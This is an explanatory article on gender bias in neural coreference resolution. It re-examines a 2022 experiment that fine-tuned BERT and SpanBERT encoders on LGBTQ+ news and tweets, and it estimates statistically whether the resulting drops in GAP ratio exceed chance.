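# Why debiasing fine-tuning sometimes fails to reduce gender disparity in coreference systems

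## Coreference systems, the gender gap and the ways of training against it

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In the sentence "Maria phoned Joan because she needed a lift", "she" could grammatically refer to either woman, but most readers choose Maria because the person who needs a lift is usually the one who phones. A coreference system is software that makes these decisions. Many systems are more accurate on "he" than on "she", and this difference is the gender gap.

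The gap matters because other software relies on coreference, including information extraction and machine translation (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*). If a program that collects facts about people resolves "she" less accurately than "he", it will miss more facts about women or attach them to the wrong person. People who go by "they" may fare even worse. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that three systems often failed to link "they" to anyone in the sentence.

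Researchers have tried to reduce the gap through training, with mixed results. In *Towards WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2022) trained language models further on LGBTQ+ news and tweets, expecting the gap to shrink. In most cases it grew slightly, and they wrote that the reasons were not yet clear. Several possible explanations involve different parts of the system or the test used to measure the gap.

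### How a neural coreference system works

*End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee et al., 2017) introduced the design that most neural systems still use in some form. It begins with spans, or unbroken runs of words. A text of T words contains T(T+1)/2 spans, so the eight words about Maria and Joan contain 36. Most spans, such as "phoned Joan because", refer to nothing. The system scores each span on how likely it is to be a mention, an expression that refers to someone or something, and drops those with low scores.

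For each remaining span i, the system looks at the earlier spans j as possible antecedents, the expressions that i might refer back to. It rates each pair with a sum:

s(i, j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i, j)

The two s_m terms are the mention scores of the two spans, and s_a measures how well the spans fit together. The option "no antecedent" always scores 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the system raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum over all options. Suppose "she" scores 2 with "Maria" and 1 with "Joan". The probabilities are then about 67% for Maria, 24% for Joan and 9% for no antecedent, so the system links "she" to "Maria". If both scores fell by 2.5, both would be negative and the system would make no link. A system can therefore do badly on a pronoun by choosing the wrong person or by linking it to no one.

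The system then joins linked mentions into clusters. If "she" links to "Maria" and a later "her" links to "she", all three belong to one cluster. That cluster is the system's list of everything in the text that refers to Maria.

The scores depend on vectors, lists of numbers that represent each span in its context. In current systems of this design, a pretrained language model called the encoder produces these vectors. BERT, a widely used encoder, was trained on books and English Wikipedia. Its training procedure selects 15% of the word pieces, masks most of them, and adjusts the model to predict the originals. *SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) changed this procedure so that the model must recover whole runs of words, 3.8 words long on average, partly from the words on either side. This suits coreference because the scoring layer represents a span largely by its first and last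 words.

Joshi, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, replaced the older encoder with BERT and trained the whole system on OntoNotes, a collection of about one million words of news, conversation, web text and other material annotated for coreference. OntoNotes has far more masculine pronouns than feminine ones. The annotations give the correct clusters but not which earlier mention each pronoun should link to, so this step, called task training, raises the total probability of all the correct antecedents. It changes every layer of BERT as well as the scoring layer, which is trained from scratch.

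Gender can influence the result through either the encoder or the scoring layer. The encoder may produce vectors that associate "physician" more strongly with "he" than with "she", because it learned from text with that pattern. The scoring layer may learn its own gender associations from the annotated examples.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a system's links that are right, and recall is the share of the right links that the system finds. Take 100 passages in which "she" refers to one of the people named. A system makes a link in 80 of them and gets 60 right. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. F1 combines the two:

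F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 here is about 67%. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a system cannot score well by linking only the easy cases.

The usual headline score on OntoNotes averages three F1 scores that compare whole clusters. It is a poor measure of how well a system handles hard pronouns. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) points out that easy links, such as repeated names, greatly outnumber ambiguous pronouns in that collection. Measuring a gender gap therefore requires a test designed for it.

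### Three tests: GAP, WinoBias and Winogender

GAP (Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns) is a test that Webster and colleagues built from Wikipedia. Each passage contains a pronoun and two names of the same gender, and the pronoun may refer to either person or to neither. One passage mentions McFerran's horse farm and continues, "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm." Here the system should link "his" to McFerran. A link counts as correct when the system puts the pronoun in a cluster with the right name, and as an error when that cluster contains the wrong name.

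The collection has 4,454 passages with two pronoun-name pairs each, and 4,000 of the 8,908 pairs form the test set. The search of Wikipedia returned nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so the researchers sampled a larger share of the feminine passages to make the numbers equal. The masculine and feminine passages may still differ in difficulty.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 invented sentences that use 40 occupations, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods*. Each sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician whether it is "he" or "she". Because most physicians in US labour statistics are men, the version with "he" matches the stereotype and the version with "she" contradicts it. In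 this first type of sentence, only knowledge of the world shows which person the pronoun refers to. In a second type, the grammar shows it, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient."

Each test sentence in Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, pairs an occupation with another participant. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic. In its companion, the ending is "was already dead", and "she" is the passenger. Sixty occupations, two sentence templates for each, two ways of naming the participant ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns (she, he, they) make 720 sentences. Crowdworkers gave the intended answer 94.9% of the time. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant to the answer, yet in tests of 2018 systems, swapping "he" for "she" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs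 for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one.

Researchers still use the constructed tests WinoBias and Winogender. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) used both to test whether the confidence of newer language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, matches their accuracy equally well for male and female pronouns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* that large models may have been trained on sentences from these tests, so a good score could reflect memorization. Even without that problem, such tests can reveal bias but cannot show that a system has none, as Rudinger and colleagues say of their own sentences.

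### Measuring the gaps

GAP yields one F1 score for feminine pronouns and one for masculine pronouns. Researchers compare them as a ratio or as a difference:

GAP ratio = F1 (feminine) ÷ F1 (masculine)

Masculine-feminine difference = F1 (masculine) − F1 (feminine)

Equal performance on feminine and masculine pronouns gives a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0. With the larger version of BERT, Joshi and colleagues reported an F1 of 83.0 on feminine pronouns and 86.9 on masculine ones, a ratio of 0.95 and a difference of 3.9 points. The same system with an older encoder scored 71.1 and 75.8, a ratio of 0.94 and a difference of 4.7 points. Overall F1 rose by more than eleven points with BERT, but the difference shrank by only 0.8. The ratio can also change when the difference does not. Scores of 50 and 60 give a ratio of 0.83, while 80 and 90 give 0.89.

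WinoBias calls for a different comparison, between sentences that match a stereotype and sentences that contradict it:

Stereotype gap = F1 (matching) − F1 (contradicting)

Zhao and colleagues found an average stereotype gap of 21.1 points across three systems. On sentences where grammar does not determine whom the pronoun refers to, the neural system of Lee and colleagues had an F1 of 76.0 when the sentence matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it contradicted it.

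Winogender results usually appear as a correlation. For each occupation o, let d(o) be the percentage of "she" sentences in which the system links the pronoun to the occupation, minus the same percentage for "he". Let w(o) be the percentage of workers in that occupation who are women. The Pearson correlation between them is

r = Σ (d(o) − d̄)(w(o) − w̄) ÷ √[Σ (d(o) − d̄)² × Σ (w(o) − w̄)²]

where d̄ and w̄ are the averages over all occupations. A value near 1 means that the system's preference for "she" rises with the share of women in the job, and a value near 0 means that it does not follow the labour statistics. The rule-based system scored 0.55 and the other two 0.31.

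Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, use a version of r based on how likely a model is to link "she" to each occupation. They found r = 0.28 for one size of the ALBERT language model and 0.50 for another, although the two were equally accurate on OntoNotes. However, r cannot detect a preference for "he" that is equal in all occupations, because adding the same amount to every d(o) leaves r unchanged. The neural system that Rudinger and colleagues tested did favour male pronouns overall, linking 87% of them to the occupation, compared with 80% of female pronouns.

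A system can therefore have a gender gap without a stereotype gap, or the reverse. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two systems tested on equal numbers of four kinds of sentence.

| | "She", matches stereotype | "She", contradicts it | "He", matches stereotype | "He", contradicts it | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
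| System B | 70 | 70 | 85 | 85 | 15 | 0 |

System A relies heavily on stereotypes, but they cause errors as often for "he" as for "she", and its accuracy averages 75% on each pronoun. System B does not use stereotypes but is less accurate on "she". Training that completely removed A's reliance on stereotypes might not improve B at all.

There is some evidence of a trade-off between the two kinds of bias in real models. In *Stereotype and Skew*, de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) hid the pronouns in WinoBias sentences and had language models fill them in. They call a general preference for one gender "skew". The extreme case is a model that always answers "he". If half the sentences call for "he", this model has an F1 of 67 on "he" and 0 on "she", whether or not the sentences match stereotypes, so its skew is very large and its stereotype gap is zero. Among the untreated models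 they compared, those with more skew tended to have less stereotyping. One correction they tried removed skew but made stereotyping worse.

Their test measured intrinsic bias, which is bias in a language model's own probabilities or internal representations, and did not involve a coreference system. When run on a finished coreference system, GAP, WinoBias and Winogender measure extrinsic bias, which is bias in how the system performs its task.

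### Three ways of training against bias

Content tuning is further training of a language model on plain text chosen for its subject or its authors, before the model learns the task. Felkner and colleagues used this method, training on LGBTQ+ text first and then on OntoNotes. Content tuning uses the same hidden-word prediction that produced BERT, and it changes only the encoder because there is no scoring layer yet. The model may come to expect different words around "she" or "gay" or "wife", but this step doesn't train it to identify which person a pronoun refers to. It can affect coreference only indirectly, through the vectors that the scoring layer later uses.

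Counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which gains a twin about a man. Lu and colleagues, who named the method, define it for a dataset D of inputs x with correct answers y. If c is the operation that swaps gendered words, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

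The answer y is the same in the original and gender-swapped copies, so the model gains nothing by treating the two genders differently. When swapping, "her" has to become "him" or "his" depending on its role in the sentence. Lu and colleagues leave gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". On Lee and colleagues' 2017 system, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) cut Lu and colleagues' measure of occupational bias by 66% with no loss of accuracy. That measure is the average difference between the scores an occupation receives with "he" and with "she", so it does not show whether the system became equally accurate on both pronouns.

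The part of the system that CDA changes depends on the data it is applied to. Lu and colleagues applied it to annotated coreference data, where it affects the scoring layer directly. Applied to plain text, it reaches only the encoder, as content tuning does. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) tested CDA on plain text, both as extra training for finished BERT models and as part of training from scratch. Webster and colleagues found that CDA during pretraining lowered r for the larger BERT from 0.37 to 0.25. About two thirds of the correlation therefore remained, even though they kept the encoder fixed while the scoring layer learned coreference, so task training could not undo the change.

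The third approach is task training on examples that contradict stereotypes. Training on an annotated sentence in which "she" refers to the physician raises the score of the link that a biased system misses, and the correction passes through the scoring layer into the encoder. Selective swapping can produce such examples. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes doing this on plain Wikipedia text by keeping the sentences that already contradict a stereotype and swapping a term in those that match one. This tilts the data against the stereotype, whereas CDA only balances it. For task training, the sentences also need coreference annotations.

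In practice the categories overlap. Zhao and colleagues trained on OntoNotes together with a gender-swapped copy, which is CDA on annotated data and also supplies many examples of women in stereotypically male jobs. They also replaced names with neutral codes and used word vectors from which earlier researchers had removed gender associations. With all three measures, the neural system's stereotype gap on the harder WinoBias sentences fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, while its OntoNotes score fell from 67.7 to 66.3. This is strong evidence that annotated examples can remove a stereotype gap, but WinoBias does not test whether the same training would also make the system resolve "she" as well as "he" in ordinary text.

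## The 2022 experiment with LGBTQ+ news and tweets

The 2022 experiment was mainly about bias against queer people, and the gender gap was a secondary question. Felkner and colleagues started from the idea that a language model trained on text by members of a minority will produce less biased output about that minority. They also expected that including queer perspectives in the training text would make a coreference system built on the model treat "she" and "he" more equally, but they did not explain why.

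### The two collections of text

The researchers gathered tweets and news articles from the start of 2015 to the end of 2021. To find tweets, they searched for the numbers of anti-transgender bills in the United States and for hashtags such as #TransRightsAreHumanRights. They then widened the search with other hashtags that appeared in the same tweets. They removed hashtags that had little to do with LGBTQ+ people (#nails, #makeup) or mainly advertised pornography, but kept other sexually explicit ones because filters for explicit content can silence queer writers. The resulting collection, QueerTwitter, contains 2,862,924 tweets.

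QueerNews, the second collection, contains 90,495 articles from US national media. The researchers found them through Media Cloud, an open-source platform for searching news. The same search terms returned fewer results there than on Twitter, so they added general words such as "gay", "lesbian", "trans" and "bisexual".

The experiment used two collections to compare text by queer people with text about them. But the collections also differ in length, style and subject. The tweets centre on a fight over legislation, while the articles could be about anything that mentions a gay person. A hashtag also does not show whether a tweet's author is queer. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *WinoQueer* that a larger collection built in much the same way probably contained some spam and irrelevant tweets.

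### Twelve coreference systems

The experiment used base and large versions of BERT and SpanBERT, with the large versions having about three times as many parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each of these four encoders on QueerNews and another on QueerTwitter, and kept the original for comparison. They then trained all twelve models on OntoNotes, so any effect of the first tuning had to persist through this second round of training to appear in the results.

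The researchers did not list their settings for the content tuning in 2022. Felkner and colleagues gave them a year later, when they followed the same procedure. They made one pass through the text and left nearly every other setting at its default. This is light compared with BERT's original training, which made many passes through its text.

They tested the finished systems on OntoNotes and GAP, without training any of them on GAP. They used OntoNotes to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns from new text, and GAP to measure the gender gap.

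### Bias against queer people

Before the coreference tests, Felkner and colleagues measured whether the encoders preferred sentences about straight couples. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ in one name or pronoun, such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him", and called this first version of their test WinoQueer-v0. For each sentence, they hid the words that the pair has in common, one at a time, and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the encoder gave to the hidden words:

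score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all the other words in S)

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the shared words. In the example these are "James", "held", "hands" and "with". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the straight sentence gets the higher score, so 50 means no overall preference.

| Encoder | Untuned | Tuned on news | Tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.77 | 57.32 | 55.33 |
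| BERT-large | 76.33 | 70.30 | 71.76 |
| SpanBERT-base | 46.00 | 50.61 | 49.64 |
| SpanBERT-large | 48.37 | 56.28 | 44.04 |

Content tuning removed most of BERT-base's preference for straight couples but much less of BERT-large's. SpanBERT had no such preference before tuning, with scores slightly below 50, and tuning on news raised the large version's score to 56.28.

The researchers took this rise as a sign that mainstream coverage uses more homophobic language than queer people on Twitter do. They may be right, but they did not fine-tune SpanBERT on ordinary news, which might have caused the same rise.

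These scores show that the tuning changed the encoders, but they do not measure whether an encoder helps a system work out who "she" refers to. A model could assign a high likelihood to "James held hands with him" and still give the scoring layer poor information about feminine pronouns.

### Accuracy and the gender gap

The systems lost little accuracy on OntoNotes. Seven of the eight tuned systems scored between 0.2 and 1.8 F1 points lower than the untuned version, and BERT-large tuned on news scored 0.2 higher. BERT-base tuned on tweets lost the most, falling from 74.1 to 72.3. On average, tuning on tweets lowered F1 by 0.85 points, compared with about 0.4 for news. These small losses rule out catastrophic forgetting as a simple explanation for the GAP results.

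On GAP, overall accuracy again fell only slightly, by at most 0.8 points. The ratio of feminine to masculine F1 moved in the wrong direction:

| Encoder | GAP ratio: untuned | GAP ratio: news | GAP ratio: tweets | F1: untuned | F1: news | F1: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| BERT-large | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| SpanBERT-base | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
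| SpanBERT-large | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.2 |

In the eight comparisons with untuned systems, the ratio fell by 0.02 in three, fell by 0.01 in four and stayed the same in one. Felkner and colleagues called the results on their hypothesis "inconclusive at best" and wrote that "the reasons for this impact are not yet clear". Shifts this small may be partly or wholly due to chance.

Tweets by queer people did not consistently lower the ratio more than news about them. News lowered it more in both SpanBERT models, tweets lowered it more in BERT-base, and the two had the same effect in BERT-large.

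The gender gap also did not change in step with the bias against queer people. BERT-base tuned on tweets improved the most on the sentence pairs, by more than 18 points, but its GAP ratio fell by 0.02, one of the three largest falls. SpanBERT-large tuned on news had the largest rise in preference for straight couples, and its ratio also fell by 0.02. If the gender gap shrank along with bias against queer people, the two ratios should have moved in opposite directions.

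The researchers also wrote that larger models generally showed less gender bias, but their GAP figures do not support this. Among the untuned systems, BERT-large has the same ratio as BERT-base, and SpanBERT-large has a lower ratio than SpanBERT-base. The paper's table includes an older system without BERT, from the creators of GAP, with an F1 of only 70.6. Its ratio of 0.95 matches that of the most accurate untuned system in the experiment, so greater accuracy had not made treatment more equal.

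### From ratios to points

A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 is hard to picture. The paper does not give separate scores for feminine and masculine pronouns, but it is possible to estimate them by treating the overall F1 as the mean of the two. If A is the overall F1 and r is the GAP ratio, then

F1 (masculine) = 2A ÷ (1 + r)

F1 (feminine) = r × F1 (masculine)

For untuned SpanBERT-large, A is 87.7 and r is 0.95, which gives 89.95 on masculine pronouns and 85.45 on feminine ones, a difference of 4.5 points. After tuning on news, A is still 87.7 but r is 0.93, which gives 90.88 and 84.52, a difference of about 6.4 points. Tuning lowered the score on feminine pronouns by roughly one point and raised the score on masculine pronouns by about the same amount.

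The gap widened differently in other comparisons. By the same calculation, BERT-base tuned on tweets lost about 1.4 points on feminine pronouns and changed almost not at all on masculine ones. BERT-large tuned on tweets seems to have lost about 1.2 points on feminine pronouns and 0.4 on masculine ones. Over all eight comparisons, the difference between masculine and feminine F1 grew by an average of 1.1 points.

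These are estimates for two reasons. The overall F1 pools the links for both genders, so it may not be exactly halfway between the two scores, though it should be close because GAP has equal numbers of masculine and feminine passages. Rounding matters more, because a ratio printed as 0.95 could be anything from 0.945 to 0.955. The gap for SpanBERT-large tuned on news could therefore have widened by anywhere from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

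### Missing measurements

Felkner and colleagues report one result for each system. They do not say which seeds they used or whether they repeated any training run, and they give no error bars, so a reader cannot tell how much the ratio would vary between training runs of the same system.

They also do not report how often "she", "he" and "they" occur in either collection. None of the search terms was a pronoun, and "lesbian" was the only listed identity word that refers specifically to women. The collections could contain more masculine than feminine pronouns, as OntoNotes does, or the opposite. Without counts, the assumption that this text would help with "she" is untested.

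The most important omission is a control experiment using the same amounts of ordinary news and tweets in the same way. If SpanBERT-large's ratio also fell to 0.93 after training on general news, the LGBTQ+ content would not explain the result, and the cause would be news text or further training of any kind. If the ratio stayed at 0.95, the content would be the most likely cause. The published experiment cannot distinguish between these cases.

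The paper also does not report precision and recall separately, so it is unclear whether the tuned systems more often linked "she" to the wrong woman or to nobody.

### Later work

The researchers do not appear to have returned to the question. In August 2022 the University of Southern California published Goodwin's account of the project, *Busting Anti-Queer Bias in Text Prediction*. It describes plans to study bias against particular groups, such as lesbians, with more targeted data, but does not mention the coreference result.

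In a much larger 2023 follow-up, Felkner and colleagues surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ people about stereotypes that had harmed them and used the answers to build a new test of 45,540 sentence pairs. They enlarged the collections to 4,339,205 tweets and 118,894 articles and fine-tuned sixteen language models on each. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with news and to 49.5 with tweets. The evidence that such text can reduce a model's bias against queer people is much stronger here than in the 2022 scores, although one model, BLOOM-560m, became more biased after fine-tuning on news.

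They did not test coreference, use GAP, or include SpanBERT among their sixteen models. They recommended that developers check how models perform in actual tasks as well as measure bias in the models themselves. The next year, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, studied antisemitism and whether GPT-3.5 could help build bias tests.

Other researchers have used the tuning method but have not investigated why it sometimes fails to reduce gender disparity. Menke and Hagendorff (2025), in *PRIDE*, tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models on QueerNews. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, used German newspaper articles and posts from the social network Mastodon. Both studies measured only bias against queer people. Morch and Braun found that this bias fell on average, but not for every model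 or every group.

The closest later test, in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025), used versions of GPT-2 that other researchers had tuned on English text with gender-neutral wording, in which "they" replaced "he" and "she". This tuning was expected to balance the models' masculine and feminine associations. Instead, the models favoured singular "they" even when earlier words made the person's gender clear. Well-meant text again had an unexpected effect on pronouns, but the test used the language models' own probabilities and no separate coreference system. The text was also very different, since its editors had deliberately removed the pronouns that GAP tests.

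A 2026 survey by Weber, Wang and colleagues, in *Queer NLP*, covers 86 papers on language technology and LGBTQ+ people, only two of which are about reducing bias in language models. Its discussion of coreference deals with misgendering and with pronouns other than "he" and "she", and includes no follow-up to the 2022 result.

The experiment would now be difficult to repeat exactly. Menke and Hagendorff could not recover QueerTwitter because Twitter had closed its academic access in 2023. They could download only 54% of the 169,298 news pages on the QueerNews list, as many of the rest were behind paywalls, blocked or gone. However, Felkner and colleagues released their models in 2022, so anyone who has the tuned encoders could still repeat the OntoNotes training with several seeds.

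## Whether the change is larger than chance

The simplest explanation for the 2022 result is that content tuning had no effect on the gender gap and the ratios moved by chance. GAP has a limited number of passages, and another set of the same size would have given somewhat different scores. Training also involves random choices, so a second run would have produced a somewhat different system. Felkner and colleagues estimated neither effect. The size of the test set is enough for a rough estimate of the first, and other researchers have measured the second in related systems.

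### The error bar on one ratio

Half of the 2,000 passages in the GAP test set have a feminine pronoun and half have a masculine one. Suppose a system gets 85.5% of the feminine passages right and 90% of the masculine ones, a ratio of 0.95. These figures are close to the estimated F1 scores of untuned SpanBERT-large. The example uses accuracy instead of F1 because the error in accuracy is easier to calculate.

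The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar passages would give. For an accuracy p measured on n passages, it is

SE(p) = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

With 1,000 passages for each gender, this gives √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0095 for the masculine accuracy and √(0.855 × 0.145 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0111 for the feminine one. The error of the ratio combines the two:

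SE(ratio) ≈ ratio × √[(SE_f ÷ p_f)² + (SE_m ÷ p_m)²]

= 0.95 × √[(0.0111 ÷ 0.855)² + (0.0095 ÷ 0.90)²] ≈ 0.016

A measured value falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, so a measured ratio of 0.95 is compatible with a true ratio from 0.92 to 0.98. Every ratio that Felkner and colleagues reported for BERT and SpanBERT lies inside that range.

Showing that a gap exists is easier than showing that it has changed. The 4.5-point gap between 90% and 85.5% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is three standard errors from zero. GAP is large enough to show that this system does worse on the feminine passages, whatever the reason.

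Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, was more pessimistic about tests of this size. Ethayarajh imagined a coreference system that is 5 points more accurate on sentences that match a gender stereotype, and asked how many sentences a researcher would need to be 95% confident that the difference is real. The calculation rests on Bernstein's inequality, a mathematical limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. For a difference δ between two groups of equal size, the requirement is

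n > (2σ² + 4δ/3) × ln 40 ÷ δ²

where σ² is the variance of what each sentence contributes to the estimate. With δ = 0.05 and σ² = 4, the answer is 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times the size of WinoBias. With the 3,160 sentences that WinoBias has, only a difference of 9.75 points or more would qualify.

The figure of 11,903 is a worst case, based on the largest possible variance, 4. A wrong answer contributes 2 or −2, depending on the sentence's group, and a right answer contributes 0, so the variance reaches 4 only if the system gets every sentence wrong. SpanBERT-large gets roughly one sentence in eight wrong on GAP. At that error rate, the variance is about 0.5 and the same formula gives roughly 1,600 sentences. Ethayarajh's own trial also suggests that the method is conservative. On data where the true difference was known, the 95% intervals contained it every time, even with samples of only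 100 examples.

The warning still holds for small differences, because the number of sentences required grows roughly with the inverse square of δ. At a variance of 0.5, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 9,500 sentences. The changes in the 2022 experiment were about 2 points or smaller.

### Two systems on the same passages

Felkner and colleagues tested every system on the same passages, so only passages that one system gets right and the other gets wrong affect the change in accuracy between them. This makes the comparison more precise than testing each system on its own set of passages. With separate sets, the standard error of a change in the ratio would have been 0.016 × √2, or 0.023, and a fall of 0.02 could easily have been due to chance.

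Assume that a tuned system and its untuned counterpart disagree in this way on 6% of passages, or 60 in every 1,000. If tuning had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either system, like a coin toss. The standard error of the change in accuracy for one gender is then √(0.06 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0077. For the change in the difference between the genders, it is 0.0077 × √2 = 0.011. The ratio has slightly more error, because the calculation divides by an accuracy below 1:

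SE(change in ratio) ≈ 0.0077 × √(1 + 0.95²) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.012

A fall of 0.02 is about 1.7 of these standard errors. If tuning had no effect, a change at least that large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. A fall of 0.01 is less than one standard error, and a change at least that large would occur about 40% of the time.

The changes involve few passages. SpanBERT-large tuned on news seems to have lost about nine feminine passages per 1,000 and gained about nine masculine ones. With 60 disagreements for each gender, the untuned system was right in about 35 of the feminine disagreements and 25 of the masculine ones. Sixty coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time. The result looks more unusual than that only because the two splits went in opposite directions.

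The assumed rate of 6% has some support. Sellam and colleagues trained the same BERT model repeatedly on standard language tasks, changing only the seed for the task training. On most tasks, two such runs gave different answers to between 3% and 9% of the examples. The rate was 12% on sentences built to defeat a common shortcut, and 26% on one small task. GAP passages are a different kind of text from OntoNotes, on which the systems learned coreference, so the true rate could well exceed 6%. The conclusion depends on it:

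| Passages on which the systems disagree | Standard error of the change in ratio | A fall of 0.02, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| 6% | 0.012 | 1.7 |
| 9% | 0.015 | 1.4 |
| 12% | 0.017 | 1.2 |

By the usual standard of 1.96 standard errors, even the largest falls would be statistically significant only if the systems disagreed on fewer than about 4% of passages.

Rounding adds a little uncertainty, raising the standard error from 0.012 to about 0.013. A printed fall of 0.02 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and a printed fall of 0.01 could be anywhere from just above zero to almost 0.02. But rounding cannot turn a rise into a fall. If one ratio rounds to 0.97 and another to 0.96, the first was also larger before rounding. The seven falls are therefore real falls in the measured scores, although the one unchanged ratio could have moved either way.

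A researcher who has the systems' answers to each passage does not need to assume a disagreement rate. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2021) had such answers for 16 coreference models in *The Gap on GAP* and used a randomization test on some of them. For each passage, this test randomly decides whether to swap two systems' answers, then recalculates the difference between their ratios. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

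Kocijan and colleagues applied the test to ratios of accuracy on a reweighted version of GAP. One BERT model had a ratio of 0.87, and a version also trained on GAP examples had a ratio of 0.97. Even for this large difference, the p-value was 0.024. Another pair of models, with ratios of 0.92 and 1.01, had a p-value of 0.017. These models were much less accurate than the 2022 systems and probably disagreed more often, so differences between them are harder to establish.

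Kocijan and colleagues also compared an older neural system with a version that added adversarial training, which was meant to help it cope with unfamiliar text. The ratios were 0.91 without the extra training and 0.90 with it, and the p-value was 0.364. They concluded that the apparent harm could be a coincidence. This pair resembles the 2022 comparisons more closely, since the two versions were about equally accurate overall and the ratio fell by 0.01 after a change in training. If the test was two-sided, the p-value corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard errors. That implies a standard error near 0.011, close to the estimate above, though rounding makes the match imprecise.

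### Seven falls and no rises

The case for a real effect rests on the direction of the changes. Seven of the eight ratios fell and none rose. If tuning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, each change would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. A sign test sets aside the unchanged ratio and gives the probability that the other seven all go the same way:

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016

The comparisons are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Felkner and colleagues compared both tuned versions of each encoder with the same untuned version. If the untuned SpanBERT-large system did unusually well on the feminine passages by chance, both of its comparisons would show a fall. If each encoder is counted once, using the average of its two changes, all four show a fall, and the probability rises to 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

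The four encoders were also trained on the same two collections of LGBTQ+ text and tested on the same 2,000 passages. If those passages happen to include a few more feminine than masculine ones that an encoder would start getting wrong after almost any further training, the ratio will fall for all four encoders, but it might not fall on another set of passages.

The sign test ignores the sizes of the changes, which the average takes into account. The mean fall over all eight comparisons is 0.0125. If σ is the standard error of one comparison, about 0.013 with rounding, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of different comparisons, then

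SE(mean) = σ × √[(1 + 7ρ) ÷ 8]

If the comparisons are uncorrelated, the mean fall is 2.8 standard errors from zero. But the two comparisons for each encoder share an untuned system, which should produce a correlation of about 0.5 between them. The average correlation over all pairs of comparisons, ρ, is then 0.07, which puts the mean fall 2.3 standard errors from zero. The mean fall is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero once ρ exceeds about 0.15, and a slight tendency for different encoders to make errors on the same passages would be enough to raise ρ that far.

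The consistent direction of the change is therefore better evidence than any single ratio. If the limited set of passages were the only source of chance variation, there would be little reason to dismiss the result.

### Randomness in training

The coin-toss calculation treats each disagreement as independent. But a training run may, by chance, produce a system that is somewhat worse at "she" in general, which shifts the results on many passages together. Testing more passages would not remove this error, because it would only measure the same system more precisely.

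In the MultiBERTs project, Sellam and colleagues measured how much such randomness affects gender bias in coreference. They trained 25 copies of BERT-base from scratch on the same text. The copies differed only in the seed, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training text. For each copy, they kept the encoder fixed and trained five scoring layers on OntoNotes, each with a different seed. They tested the systems on Winogender and calculated r, the measure of occupational stereotyping.

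Accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of 62.6%, but r ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these systems might have reported almost no occupational stereotyping or a great deal of it, depending on the seed.

Most of this variation came from the encoders. When Sellam and colleagues averaged r over the five scoring layers for each copy of BERT, the averages still varied by 0.11 around their mean, compared with about 0.05 if the copies had been interchangeable. They also trained 25 scoring layers on each of several copies. Two of these copies had average correlations of 0.37 and 0.57 (p = 0.009 for the difference), although the same procedure had produced both.

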